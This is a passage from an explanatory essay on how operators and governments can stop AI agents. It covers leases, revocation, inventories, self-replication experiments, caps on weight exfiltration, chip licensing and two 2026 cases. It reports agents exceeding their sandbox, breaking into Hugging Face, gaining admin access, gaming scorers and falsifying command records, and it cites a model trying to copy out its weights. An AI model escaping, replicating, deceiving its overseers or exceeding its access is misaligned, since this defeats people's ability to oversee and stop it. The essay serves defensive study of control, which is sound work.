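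If the agent program checks its own lease and the receiving service does not, a request can arrive after the lease has expired. Kleppmann (2016) explains how this can happen without malicious intent. A program confirms that its lease is valid and then pauses, perhaps because the computer is clearing unused memory, which has sometimes taken minutes. When it resumes, it sends the request. Another check just before sending doesn't help, because the program can also pause after that check. The network can also delay a request, as in an incident at GitHub where messages arrived about 90 seconds late.

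Kleppmann's solution is a fencing token, a number that the issuer raises each time it grants a lease. A program that holds a lease attaches its number to every request. In his example, one program receives number 33 and then pauses for so long that its lease expires. A second program receives 34 and writes to a storage service. When the first program resumes and sends a request with 33, the service rejects the request because it has already processed one with 34. This works even if every clock is wrong, but the service has to check the numbers.

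To shut down every agent, an operator also has to send each service a new minimum number directly. Kleppmann's storage service starts rejecting 33 only when it receives the second program's request, which carries a higher number. In a shutdown, no second program takes over, so the service would still accept 33.

AWS offers something similar, using dates instead of numbers. Nobody can revoke its temporary credentials, but AWS checks their permissions each time a program uses them, so an administrator can add a rule that denies every request made with temporary credentials issued before a chosen time. Programs that should keep running then need new credentials. The agent being stopped could also get new ones, so the operator must prevent that too.

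### How the lease compares with the cutout switches

Of the methods described so far, the lease is most like the cutout switches. An agent whose lease has lapsed can keep sending requests, as MCAS kept sending commands, but the services reject them. The operator doesn't have to contact any of the copies, so the chance of success doesn't fall as their number grows. For this to work, the issuer has to refuse to renew the leases, and the services have to check that a lease is still valid.

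The lease has one advantage over the cutout switches, which is that a copy's permission lapses without anyone acting if the issuer breaks down or the copy loses its connection to it. The switches work only if a pilot moves them, and on Lion Air 610 nobody did, so the motor kept running.

The switches act much faster than a lease. On Ethiopian 302, they had stopped the motor by the next MCAS command, five seconds later. The recording ended less than four minutes after the first MCAS command, so a five-minute lease on the motor's power could have expired too late. For systems that can do serious damage within minutes, a lease can only be a backup to something faster.

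An expired lease also blocks a copy only from services that check the lease. The copy can still compute, write to its own disk, read public web pages and use any service that accepts a different credential. The AWS rule, for example, has no effect on long-term credentials, so an agent that holds one can continue to use it.

Leases are also harder to enforce across services with different owners. One company can require a lease for all its own services, but several companies would have to agree on who issues leases and whose refusal counts. On the open internet, most services have no reason to check any particular company's leases.

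An issuer outage stops healthy agents along with faulty ones, which may be dangerous if the agents do essential work. According to Microsoft, an application that has trouble getting a new token can keep running on its old one, but only until it expires. Operators can run spare issuers, but then a decision to refuse renewal has to reach all of them. They could also let services accept expired leases during an outage, but an agent or attacker able to disconnect the issuer could then keep working indefinitely. It seems better to give essential tasks longer leases and keep those tasks separate from risky ones.

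Restoring agents stopped by mistake also takes time. Microsoft notes that after an administrator disables an account and immediately enables it again, SharePoint and Teams typically take 15 minutes to recognize the change, and Exchange takes 35 to 40. Operators who expect a long recovery may hesitate to stop an agent on weak evidence.

Whoever controls renewal can keep a harmful agent running or halt every useful one, which makes the issuer a target. An attacker who stole its signing key could create leases that services accept. An agent with broad permissions may not need to attack the issuer. Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant* lists several permissions that allow software to create new agent identities, the accounts under which agents sign in. An agent with one of these permissions could create a new identity after losing its own. Microsoft's policy for blocking all agent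 identities also covers new ones, so an operator who suspects this should use that policy and not just disable the agent's current account.

### Checking that everything has stopped

Once *T* has passed since the issuer began refusing, the operator can conclude that no copy, including any that never replied, is acting through the services that check the lease. The same reasoning applies to Gray and Cheriton's file server after a crash. Even if the server has lost its list of leaseholders, it can proceed safely after waiting for the longest term it ever granted.

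The operator still needs an inventory, because expiry covers only the agents and credentials in the scheme. The inventory should be made before an incident and record each agent's owner, the machines it runs on, every credential it holds and the services that accept them. If nobody knows to contact an agent, it won't appear in a list of copies that failed to reply. Checking a sample is no substitute, because if one of 1,200 copies is still running, a random check of 100 has only about an 8% chance of finding it.

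Identity services can supply part of the inventory. Microsoft creates agent identities from templates called blueprints. Administrators can see every identity made from a blueprint, along with its owners and the people accountable for it. They can disable a blueprint to stop all of its agents from signing in. Deleting the blueprint also deletes the agents' identities, which cannot be undone after 30 days. Disabling is better during an investigation because it keeps the records.

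Such a list can be incomplete. Agents built with earlier versions of Microsoft's tools may use ordinary software accounts, which a policy aimed at agent identities doesn't cover. Agents that sign in through user accounts need a separate policy. Microsoft also recommends starting each policy in a mode that only reports what it would have blocked. That is sensible for a test, but an operator who first follows the instructions during an emergency could leave the policy in that mode, and it wouldn't stop any agents.

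The operator can then compare the inventory with the logs. Microsoft Entra lets administrators filter sign-in records by type of agent to look for agents that are still getting tokens. But a service that checks tokens by itself doesn't contact Entra when an agent uses one, so an agent could be missing from the sign-in records and still be using an old token. To find it, the operator has to check the logs of the services that receive the requests.

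A rehearsal would show how long each service takes to start refusing requests. ERNW measured this by sending a request every ten seconds after each revocation and recording when the service first rejected one. An operator could do the same with a test agent that has the same kinds of credentials as the real agents but can't do any damage. A service that keeps accepting the test agent's requests after *T* either isn't checking the lease or is accepting some other credential.

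During a real shutdown, the operator should put each agent in the inventory into one of three groups: confirmed stopped, unable to act because all of its credentials have expired or been withdrawn, or unresolved. The shutdown is complete only when the unresolved group is empty, and even then it may have missed agents that the inventory doesn't list. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities might lead teams to build agents under ordinary software accounts, where they would be harder to find next time.

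## Copied model weights and switches built into chips

An expired lease cuts an agent off from the services that check the lease. It has no effect on a copy of the model that runs from its own weights on someone else's machine, because that copy can run without the developer's permission. A thief might have taken the weights, the developer might have published them, or an agent might have copied them.

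### Starting copies inside a deployment

Reports that an AI system can copy itself may refer to any of four abilities: starting another copy inside an existing deployment, moving its weights off the developer's servers, obtaining hardware to run them, and staying in operation on that hardware. A system that only starts extra copies inside its own deployment hasn't escaped, since the operator can delete them with the usual controls. To escape for good, it would need the other three abilities.

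Agents readily start copies inside a deployment. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a service on a Kubernetes cluster and had them keep its response time below 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The agents had the cluster's command tool, manuals and logs, but were not told to replicate. Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen-2.5-72B both fixed the overload by adding copies in all ten of their trials. Qwen made more copies than the task needed every time, which Claude Sonnet 4 never did. When the instructions forbade using more of the cluster's resources, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped adding copies, but Qwen3-32B still added them in 90% of trials.

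*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder version of the test. The agent had instructions to keep its service available while an automatic process kept reducing the number of copies. If the agent raised the number, the process soon lowered it again. To succeed, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process did not affect. Of 21 model versions, 18 started at least one new copy in some trials, but 14 never succeeded. The most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended reasoning, succeeded in 70% of trials. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

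"Self-replication" is a strong word for this behavior. The agents were following instructions to keep a service running, with tools meant for that purpose, and the weights never left the cluster. But the results matter to an operator who tries to stop an agent by reducing its replicas. An agent with permission to create deployments can start again elsewhere in the same cluster, so the operator should withdraw that permission first.

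### Getting out and finding hardware

The UK government's AI Security Institute built *RepliBench* to test the abilities an AI model would need to escape. Its 20 evaluations include copying weights off a server under various security measures, opening a cloud account, passing an identity check and setting up copies across a network. The tests ran in a sandbox and used simulated companies and payment services where possible.

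The best of the seven models in the original study was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations. A model that succeeds in only 7% of tries can meet that standard. None of the models passed the identity check, and they struggled with the more realistic defenses around weights. Each evaluation covers one component of replication, so an agent that can't do one of them probably can't replicate on its own, but an agent that can do them all might still fail to put them together unnoticed.

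The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives newer official figures. On 11 of the RepliBench evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and weaker at setting up copies on new machines and keeping access to them. The institute thought these models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions, and it had seen no model try to do so spontaneously.

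Setting up the copy is also where models have since improved most. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested a whole sequence at once by telling each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and set up a working copy of a model there. The numbers in the Qwen models' names give their size in billions of parameters, the learned numbers that make up the weights. The last two columns leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

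| Model | Refused | Took control of the machine | Set up a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10% | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62% | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 4% | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0% | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19% | 58% | 33% |

Opus 4 took control in all 36 of its runs but produced only two working copies. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, produced 29 in 36 runs. OpenAI's models improved from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4.

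The researchers gave the agents a lot of help. The prompt named the target, which had a single simple weakness, no defensive software and processors large enough for the model. The researchers also stored login details where a successful intruder would find them, and put the weights on the starting machine. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because a model served through an API has no access to its own. The experiment therefore didn't test whether a leading closed model could get its own weights past its developer's security.

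The copies could also make further copies. Given a single prompt, Qwen3.6-27B set up three copies in succession on rented machines across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a 2026 study, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, researchers released an AI-driven worm into an isolated virtual network. Individual break-in attempts often failed, but the surviving copies kept trying until one succeeded.

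Staying in operation is harder to test. RepliBench covers it with exercises such as following a fixed specification to build a control system for a network of machines. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, nobody tried to remove the copies, whereas a model that had really escaped would have to survive cloud companies closing its accounts and owners repairing their machines.

Air and colleagues cite an experiment on whether an agent would try to escape. Researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. Such results depend on situations that researchers construct. An agent could also spread without a motive of its own if a criminal or a government instructed it to.

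### Why limits on outgoing data matter

Large weights take time to move. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte (TB), which is the size of a model with one trillion parameters stored at one byte each. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, copying it takes

(10¹² bytes × 8 bits per byte) ÷ 10⁹ bits per second = 8,000 seconds

or about 2.2 hours. If the developer lets only 10 gigabytes (GB) a day leave the servers, it takes 100 days.

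The difference matters because defenders are often slow to notice an intruder. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for companies. By then, only a tenth of the model's weights would have been copied under the cap, too little to run the model, whereas without a cap the whole file would have been copied on the first morning.

A cap is practical because text takes up little space. If an answer of about 700 words takes up 4 kilobytes, 10 GB is enough for 2.5 million answers. But a service that sends a billion answers a day needs 4 TB, so a single cap for the whole company would let the weights through. The developer would have to limit each cluster separately. If the traffic were split evenly over 100 clusters, each would send 40 GB a day, and copying the weights out through one of them would take at least 25 days.

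A cap of 10 GB a day protects smaller models much less. A thief could copy the 119 GB of weights that Qwen3.5-122B uses in 12 days, and those of a model with nine billion parameters in less than one day. Compressing the trillion-parameter model to a quarter of its size would also cut the time needed to copy it from 100 days to 25.

A cap also does not stop copies from leaving by another route, such as on an employee's disk. Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that training leaves copies of the weights on many chips and produces many saved versions. Even a developer that wanted to delete a model would struggle to prove it had deleted every copy.

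### Removing copies faster than they spread

Once copies are running on machines outside the deployment, people have to find and remove them while the remaining ones may be making more. A simple model shows how this race goes. If each copy produces *r* new copies a day on average, and responders remove a fraction *k* of the copies each day, then the expected number after *t* days is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ × (1 + *r* − *k*)ᵗ

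where *N*₀ is the number at the start. With 100 copies, *r* = 0.2 and *k* = 0.3, the number shrinks by 10% a day, and about 44 days pass before fewer than one is expected. If the rates are the other way round, the number doubles in about a week and reaches roughly 6,600 by day 44.

An expected number of copies just under one is still a poor basis for declaring success. Bringing that number below 0.01 takes 88 days, at which point there is at most a 1% chance that any copy remains.

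Delay makes removal take longer. If responders need 10 days to notice the copies, and *r* is 0.2 throughout, the 100 copies become about 620 before removal starts. Clearing them then takes about 61 days instead of 44.

Average rates can also be misleading, because responders will remove the easy copies first. Suppose responders can't reach five of the 100 copies, perhaps because those copies are in a country that won't cooperate. Even if responders removed the other 95 on the first day, the five would grow back to 100 in about 16 days at *r* = 0.2.

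The experiments do not give a realistic value for *r*. Air and colleagues report that one replication takes 30 to 60 minutes, and that 6% of runs succeeded when the agent also had to launch its successor. If there were an endless supply of vulnerable machines with suitable processors, a copy that made 24 attempts a day at that rate would add about 1.4 copies daily, and the number of copies would grow even if responders found every copy within a day. Few servers on the internet have such processors, and the researchers think that finding suitable targets is probably the main obstacle to replication outside a laboratory.

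Given the shortage, responders can also lower *r* by repairing the weakness that copies use to get into new machines and by asking cloud companies to check new customers more carefully. These measures help against every copy at once, including those that nobody has found.

### Published weights

A model is hardest to shut down when its weights are openly published. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, the developer can take down the original page but not the copies. Barnett considers the release of a dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If the developer shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might be able to keep the weights from spreading further, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

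Publishing a model's weights also removes a step from an escape, because an agent running on that model doesn't have to get the weights past a developer's security or a cap on outgoing data. In some of the runs by Air and colleagues, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the starting machine. Training a model to refuse offers little protection either, since anyone with the weights can train the refusals away.

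The UK AI Security Institute notes that open models allow wider innovation and independent scrutiny. But developers can't recall weights once they are published, so they have to decide before release whether the benefits outweigh that loss of control, which depends on what the model can do.

Keeping the strongest models closed delays the problem by months. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. When a closed model gains a dangerous ability, defenders have roughly the length of that gap to fix the weaknesses it can exploit before an open-weight model, which nobody can recall, has the same ability.

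### Chips that need a license

Copies of a model's weights can be stored anywhere, but running them requires processors, so a switch built into the processors would restore a physical way to shut the model down. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid "operating license".

Such a license would be a lease enforced by the chip itself. The chip could generate a random number and send it to a licensing authority. If the authority agreed to renew, it would sign the number and return it with a new time limit. The chip would check the signature against a key stored in its circuits and would stop calculating if the limit passed without a renewal. Because the number would be different each time, nobody could reuse an old license.

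A chip license would stop copies that the developer has no other way to stop. A stolen model running on a stranger's server needs none of the developer's credentials, but it would stop when the server's chips lost their license. The chip license resembles the 737's cutout switches more than a credential lease does, because it disables the machinery instead of blocking the results.

The license would be tied to a chip, not a model. To stop an escaped copy without disrupting anyone else, the authority would have to know which chips were running it. Barnett proposes that new chips should also have to prove their location to function, which would help the authority find those running the copy. Verifying that a chip runs only approved models would be more useful, but the monitoring tools needed for this still exist mainly as prototypes.

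### Objections to licensed chips

Chips already sold have no such switch, and it would be hard to add one that their owners couldn't remove. If total computing capacity doubled every year and every new chip had the switch, the old chips would make up only an eighth of capacity after three years. That would matter much more for training a leading model, which may take 10,000 to 100,000 processors, than for running an escaped copy. The old chips would still exist in the same numbers, and according to Barnett, a cluster of only a few processors can run the finished model.

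Consumer hardware raises a similar difficulty. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report experiments at Anthropic on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and television boxes. A model with nine billion parameters got inference running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed a simplified version of the whole process, and the researchers expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

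A license requirement for data center chips would not cover such devices, and extending it to every oven and television would be absurd. The best reply is that household copies would be slow and less capable. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If the number of copies doubled every three days, *r* would be about 0.26, so responders would have to remove more than a quarter of the copies every day, with no central point to shut off. A switch in the largest chips would still keep the most capable models off unlicensed hardware for a while, but that period gets shorter as small models improve.

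Owners might also tamper with the switch, since they have the chip and can take as long as they like. CNAS acknowledges that existing versions of the technology would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. The engineer James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks in each chip, so that disabling one would achieve nothing. Inspectors and sealed cameras could add protection in large data centers. These measures would make it very expensive to unlock a hundred thousand chips for a secret training run, but a government that only wanted to run a stolen model might need to unlock only eight.

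Buyers are likely to object most strongly to the power of whoever holds the signing key. A country that could refuse licenses could switch off another country's AI services in a trade dispute. Splitting the key would help. If a license needed signatures from any three of five holders in different countries, no single holder could shut down a rival's chips or keep a dangerous system running. But any three together could do either, so buyers would have to trust the holders not to join forces in this way. CNAS says that countries with access to the chips would need to coordinate to ensure that all cutting-edge ones have the mechanism, which seems unlikely while one side controls the switch.

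An outage at the licensing authority would affect more systems than one at an ordinary lease issuer, because it could stop every licensed chip, including those that hospitals and banks rely on. A chip that renewed a 30-day license every day could keep working through an outage of about four weeks, but it could also keep running an escaped model for about that long after the authority refused to renew. At *r* = 0.2 with no removals, copies would multiply more than 200-fold in 30 days.

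As with credentials, designers could ease this trade-off by adding an immediate stop order and keeping the license as a backup for chips that someone has disconnected from the network. This seems the most promising arrangement, although it would let the keyholders accidentally cause a mass outage more quickly.

### What governments could do about escaped copies

Most existing chips have no switch, so governments would have to rely on finding copies of the weights. They could order cloud companies to close the accounts that pay to run the copies, and help the owners of infected machines remove them. Barnett suggests enlisting internet providers to look for the data transfers of hidden training runs, and the same method might reveal large copies of weights being transferred. Air and colleagues warn that detection would be difficult because large model files and new model servers are routine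 in the AI industry.

Control over chips would be a more drastic step. Barnett describes a plan in which states would gather AI chips into monitored data centers and let foreign inspectors check them. This is more feasible than it sounds because most of the world's AI computing capacity is already in relatively few large centers. To contain a dangerous model that already exists, however, governments would have to include every small cluster that could run it. If they couldn't trust the monitoring, they might have to disconnect the chips from power and let rivals confirm that the chips were off. Disconnecting them would also end every useful service they provide.

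Barnett therefore recommends acting before a dangerous model exists. Governments could track chips as manufacturers sell them and encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it. These steps cost far less than searching for hidden chips later. They also give a few cloud companies more control over who can use AI, which some governments and businesses will see as a serious drawback.

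A 2025 report by RAND's Michael Vermeer, who has called a global cutoff almost impossible, explored more extreme countermeasures. One is to shut down the global internet, which would bring *r* close to zero for copies that spread over the network. It wouldn't stop existing copies, since a copy with its own weights and processors can run without a connection. Any that survived could start spreading again when the connection returned. Responders would also lose their main way to find copies and send repairs, and card payments, hospital systems and much of the telephone network would fail.

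The other countermeasure is to disable electronics over a wide area with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which in practice means exploding nuclear weapons above the atmosphere. In 1962, a single American test over the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. Societies now depend far more on electronics, and a pulse strong enough to destroy servers could also disable power grids, water pumps and medical equipment. People would die, probably in large numbers if the power stayed off for long. Barnett notes that even this might fail, because some data centers are shielded against such pulses.

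Measures this harmful could make sense only against a system that threatened something worse, and many escaped systems would not. Barnett accepts that some could spread widely without being anywhere near capable of large-scale harm. A government would do better to spend months patiently removing those, as it does with ordinary computer worms.

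## How two AI systems were stopped in 2026

People stopped two prominent AI systems in the summer of 2026 without shutting down the internet or seizing any chips. In June, a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from all customers, which it could do alone. In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, shut out hundreds of OpenAI's agents that had broken into its servers. At least two companies had to act to stop the agents, and for a week they did not know they were dealing with the same ones.

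### The order to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Programs called classifiers sorted requests by subject and sent any that touched on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was available only to a small group of security teams and infrastructure companies.

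Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios headline that put the deadline at 90 minutes. As of October, the government had neither published the directive nor stated its legal basis.

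CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it had no way to separate foreign nationals from its other users in the time it had. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners living in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Email addresses and payment cards don't establish nationality either. Business customers' users are even harder to screen, because an API key identifies the company that pays, not the person who typed the request. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, told companies to consider whether they now needed internal controls to check their users' nationality.

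Anthropic said the order recalled a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The security teams using Mythos 5 also lost access. Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers whose software could switch models could continue with a weaker one.

Anthropic complied but disputed the grounds. The government's letter gave no details of its security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration that the company reviewed, the technique turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them without any bypass. Anthropic had a large commercial interest in saying so, but the government disclosed no specific finding that would let anyone check the company's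 account.

The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover the conditions under which a stopped system may restart.

The episode is good evidence that a company can withdraw a model from all its users at very short notice if it alone controls the service. Customers never had the weights, so there were no stray copies to find. But it was an easy test of stopping a dangerous system, because neither model acted against the stop and the company carrying it out cooperated. The withdrawal also cut off only the models' output, so customers' programs kept their credentials and scheduled jobs, as the hospital's purchasing agents would have.

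### Shutting the agents out of Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off and meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, later investigated at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages through a shared software store and about 700 that joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Many of the agents had tasks with no valid solution and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

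Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August. The dates for July 12 and 13 come from Wijk and colleagues and from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarizes Hugging Face's own reconstruction.

| Date (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads OpenAI's staff to the test, and they let it continue |
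| July 5 | OpenAI takes the software store offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 11, 04:38 | Agents first extract confidential data from a Hugging Face server |
| July 12, about 01:30 | Many of the agents stop at the same moment |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cuts off the rest; the last recorded action is at 14:14 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing its source |
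| July 19, 12:03 | A monitoring alert at OpenAI reports unusual activity |
| July 19, 17:37 | OpenAI begins stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | The two companies connect their investigations |
| July 23 | OpenAI's staff report that they have shut down all work using the main model's family |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and inference for the main model and its derivatives |
| July 29 | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family |

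OpenAI had several chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that they did not have to stop it. A week later the agents' traffic overloaded the software store, and investigators found agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI built a new store, blocked the routes the agents had used and restarted the tests on July 7, but agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

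The repairs addressed particular flaws in the store but didn't remove the agents' reason for exploiting it. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the permitted way, so many agents again had tasks they could complete only by cheating. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response also didn't yet know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant.

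Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the combination of several signals with revealing the attack. According to noze, several layers of the company's defenses had produced signals, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, and nobody put them together while the attack was spreading. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

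The company blocked the agents' network access, closed the two weaknesses they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It also asked Modal, a cloud company, to lock the agents out of a customer's environment that they had taken over and were using as a base. About 58 hours passed between the first extraction of data and the last recorded action.

In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) said that Hugging Face's security team and agents had detected and stopped the activity. However, Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, ended together around 01:30 on July 12. They think an outside process probably killed these agents, because so many exited at once and none had discussed running out of budget, but they did not establish what the process was. Activity had therefore dropped, perhaps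 partly by accident, well before Hugging Face acted. It had not ended, since noze gives 3,892 recorded actions for July 12 and 1,130 for July 13, out of about 17,600. Hugging Face stopped the remaining activity.

The final cut worked without the agents' cooperation. Some tried credentials that no longer worked. One took an error message to mean that the service was overloaded, and waited for it to recover. Another posted on the message board that a credential had become invalid. Hugging Face could refuse the agents' requests without finding them, as with an expired lease, but this protected only its own systems, and the surviving agents were still running at OpenAI.

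### Tracing the agents to OpenAI

On July 16, Hugging Face still did not know who was behind the attack. It could not tell whether the agents used a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model on the attacker's own machines. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

The company's investigators also had trouble getting AI models to help them analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models they tried first refused because their safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone carrying one out. The attacking agents were running with such filters switched off. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and finished in hours what would usually take days. Nobody can recall published weights, which helped the defenders in this case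 because no provider could cut off their access to the model.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about activity inside its network, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym. They saw no link to Hugging Face until July 20, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face, which had locked the agents out a week earlier, confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials.

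Stopping the agents at their source was also slow. Five and a half hours passed between the alert on July 19 and the first stopped runs. During that time, according to OpenAI, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. Some of the agents active that day used a different internal model. They had regained administrator access to the software store with signing keys that earlier agents had left in a readable part of it, so ending the earlier agents' runs alone would not have removed the access those agents had gained.

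Over the following hours, responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that carried their messages. They then blocked ExploitGym from running and cut most of the research environment's outgoing connections. On July 28 OpenAI announced that it had deactivated the prototype behind most of the attack, encrypted it and restricted access to it. The next day its staff shut down another saved version from the same family, which had been handling little traffic. Although OpenAI ran these models on systems it controlled, it took ten days to get from stopping the first run to shutting down the last known version.

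### Recognition, authority and reach

On the 737 MAX, the two pilots could notice the fault, decide to cut the power and reach the switches from their seats. The crew of Ethiopian 302 did so in under a minute. In neither AI case could the same people do all three.

In June the government identified the danger and gave the order, but only Anthropic could carry it out. The two disagreed about whether there was a fault. The pilots struggled to identify what was wrong, but it was obvious to everyone on board that the nose was going down. Whether Fable 5 had a fault depended on a judgment about how much a bypass would help an attacker, which no instrument measures.

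In July, the ability to stop the agents was split among several companies. Hugging Face recognized the attack and controlled its own servers, but had no authority over the agents and did not know whom to ask. OpenAI had full authority over the agents and could reach the machines they ran on, but did not know where they had gone. If Hugging Face had been unable to refuse the agents' requests itself, the attack could have continued until OpenAI noticed on July 19.

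The closest parallel to the Lion Air 610 cockpit came earlier, on June 27. OpenAI's responders had an alert and had traced it to a particular test, which their company could end. Like the flight's crew, they had a working switch, but the symptoms did not look like the emergency it was meant for. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

People may fail to use a stop switch even when the emergency is obvious and the switch is within reach. Perez describes an accident at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use, until a transit employee halted the escalator. The man died ten days later.

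AI agents can also corrupt the evidence that people use to decide whether to stop a system. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of a command, making it appear that they had run a different one. These were small tests, and the agents' stated purpose was to deceive an automated scorer, not people, but a responder reading the same transcripts could still have been misled.

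OpenAI is building software to halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task. It plans to specify who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. It is also working on a way to end a test automatically, as a lease would, if the people alerted don't respond within a short time.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Even if that estimate is right, someone would still have had to act on the alert, and nobody did on June 27.

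### How often people stop harmful AI systems

Two cases are too few to show how often AI systems are stopped. Perez looked for a pattern in about 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. For each incident, two language models from different laboratories independently recorded whether anything had stopped the system, who had stopped it and, if nobody had, whether it could have been stopped. Both followed a protocol Perez had fixed in advance.

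Perez retained 1,213 incidents for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, or about 970, the system was not stopped. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, mostly someone had a practical way to intervene, but nobody had clear legal or institutional authority to use it. With vehicles, robots and other systems that act physically or autonomously, the technical means were mostly missing.

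Stops were also more common for more autonomous systems, possibly because a driverless car or a robot usually has an identifiable operator who can take it out of service, whereas many people may have passed on a faked video. This pattern is consistent with the lack of technical means, which concerns only the incidents where nobody intervened.

The 80% figure does not measure how often attempts to stop AI fail. An incident usually enters such a database because harm occurred, so if someone stops a system in time, there may be nothing to report. Some incidents were also over before anyone noticed them. For example, once a swindler has used a cloned voice to obtain a bank transfer, there may be no running system left to stop.

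Coding with models from rival laboratories helps catch errors peculiar to one of them, but the two models were probably trained on much of the same text and could make the same mistakes, which their agreement would not reveal. Deciding whether a stop was possible also means judging something that never happened, and a brief news story may leave out who controlled the system or what they tried. The broad contrast between legal and technical gaps is plausible because it matches what one would expect of deepfakes and cars, but the exact percentage deserves less confidence.

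The July intrusion also fits poorly into a division between missing authority and missing means. OpenAI had the authority and the means on June 27, but its staff did not recognize that they should use them. Perez's wider theory does treat the evidence needed to trigger a stop as a separate question, which was the most important one in this case.

### Who may order a stop

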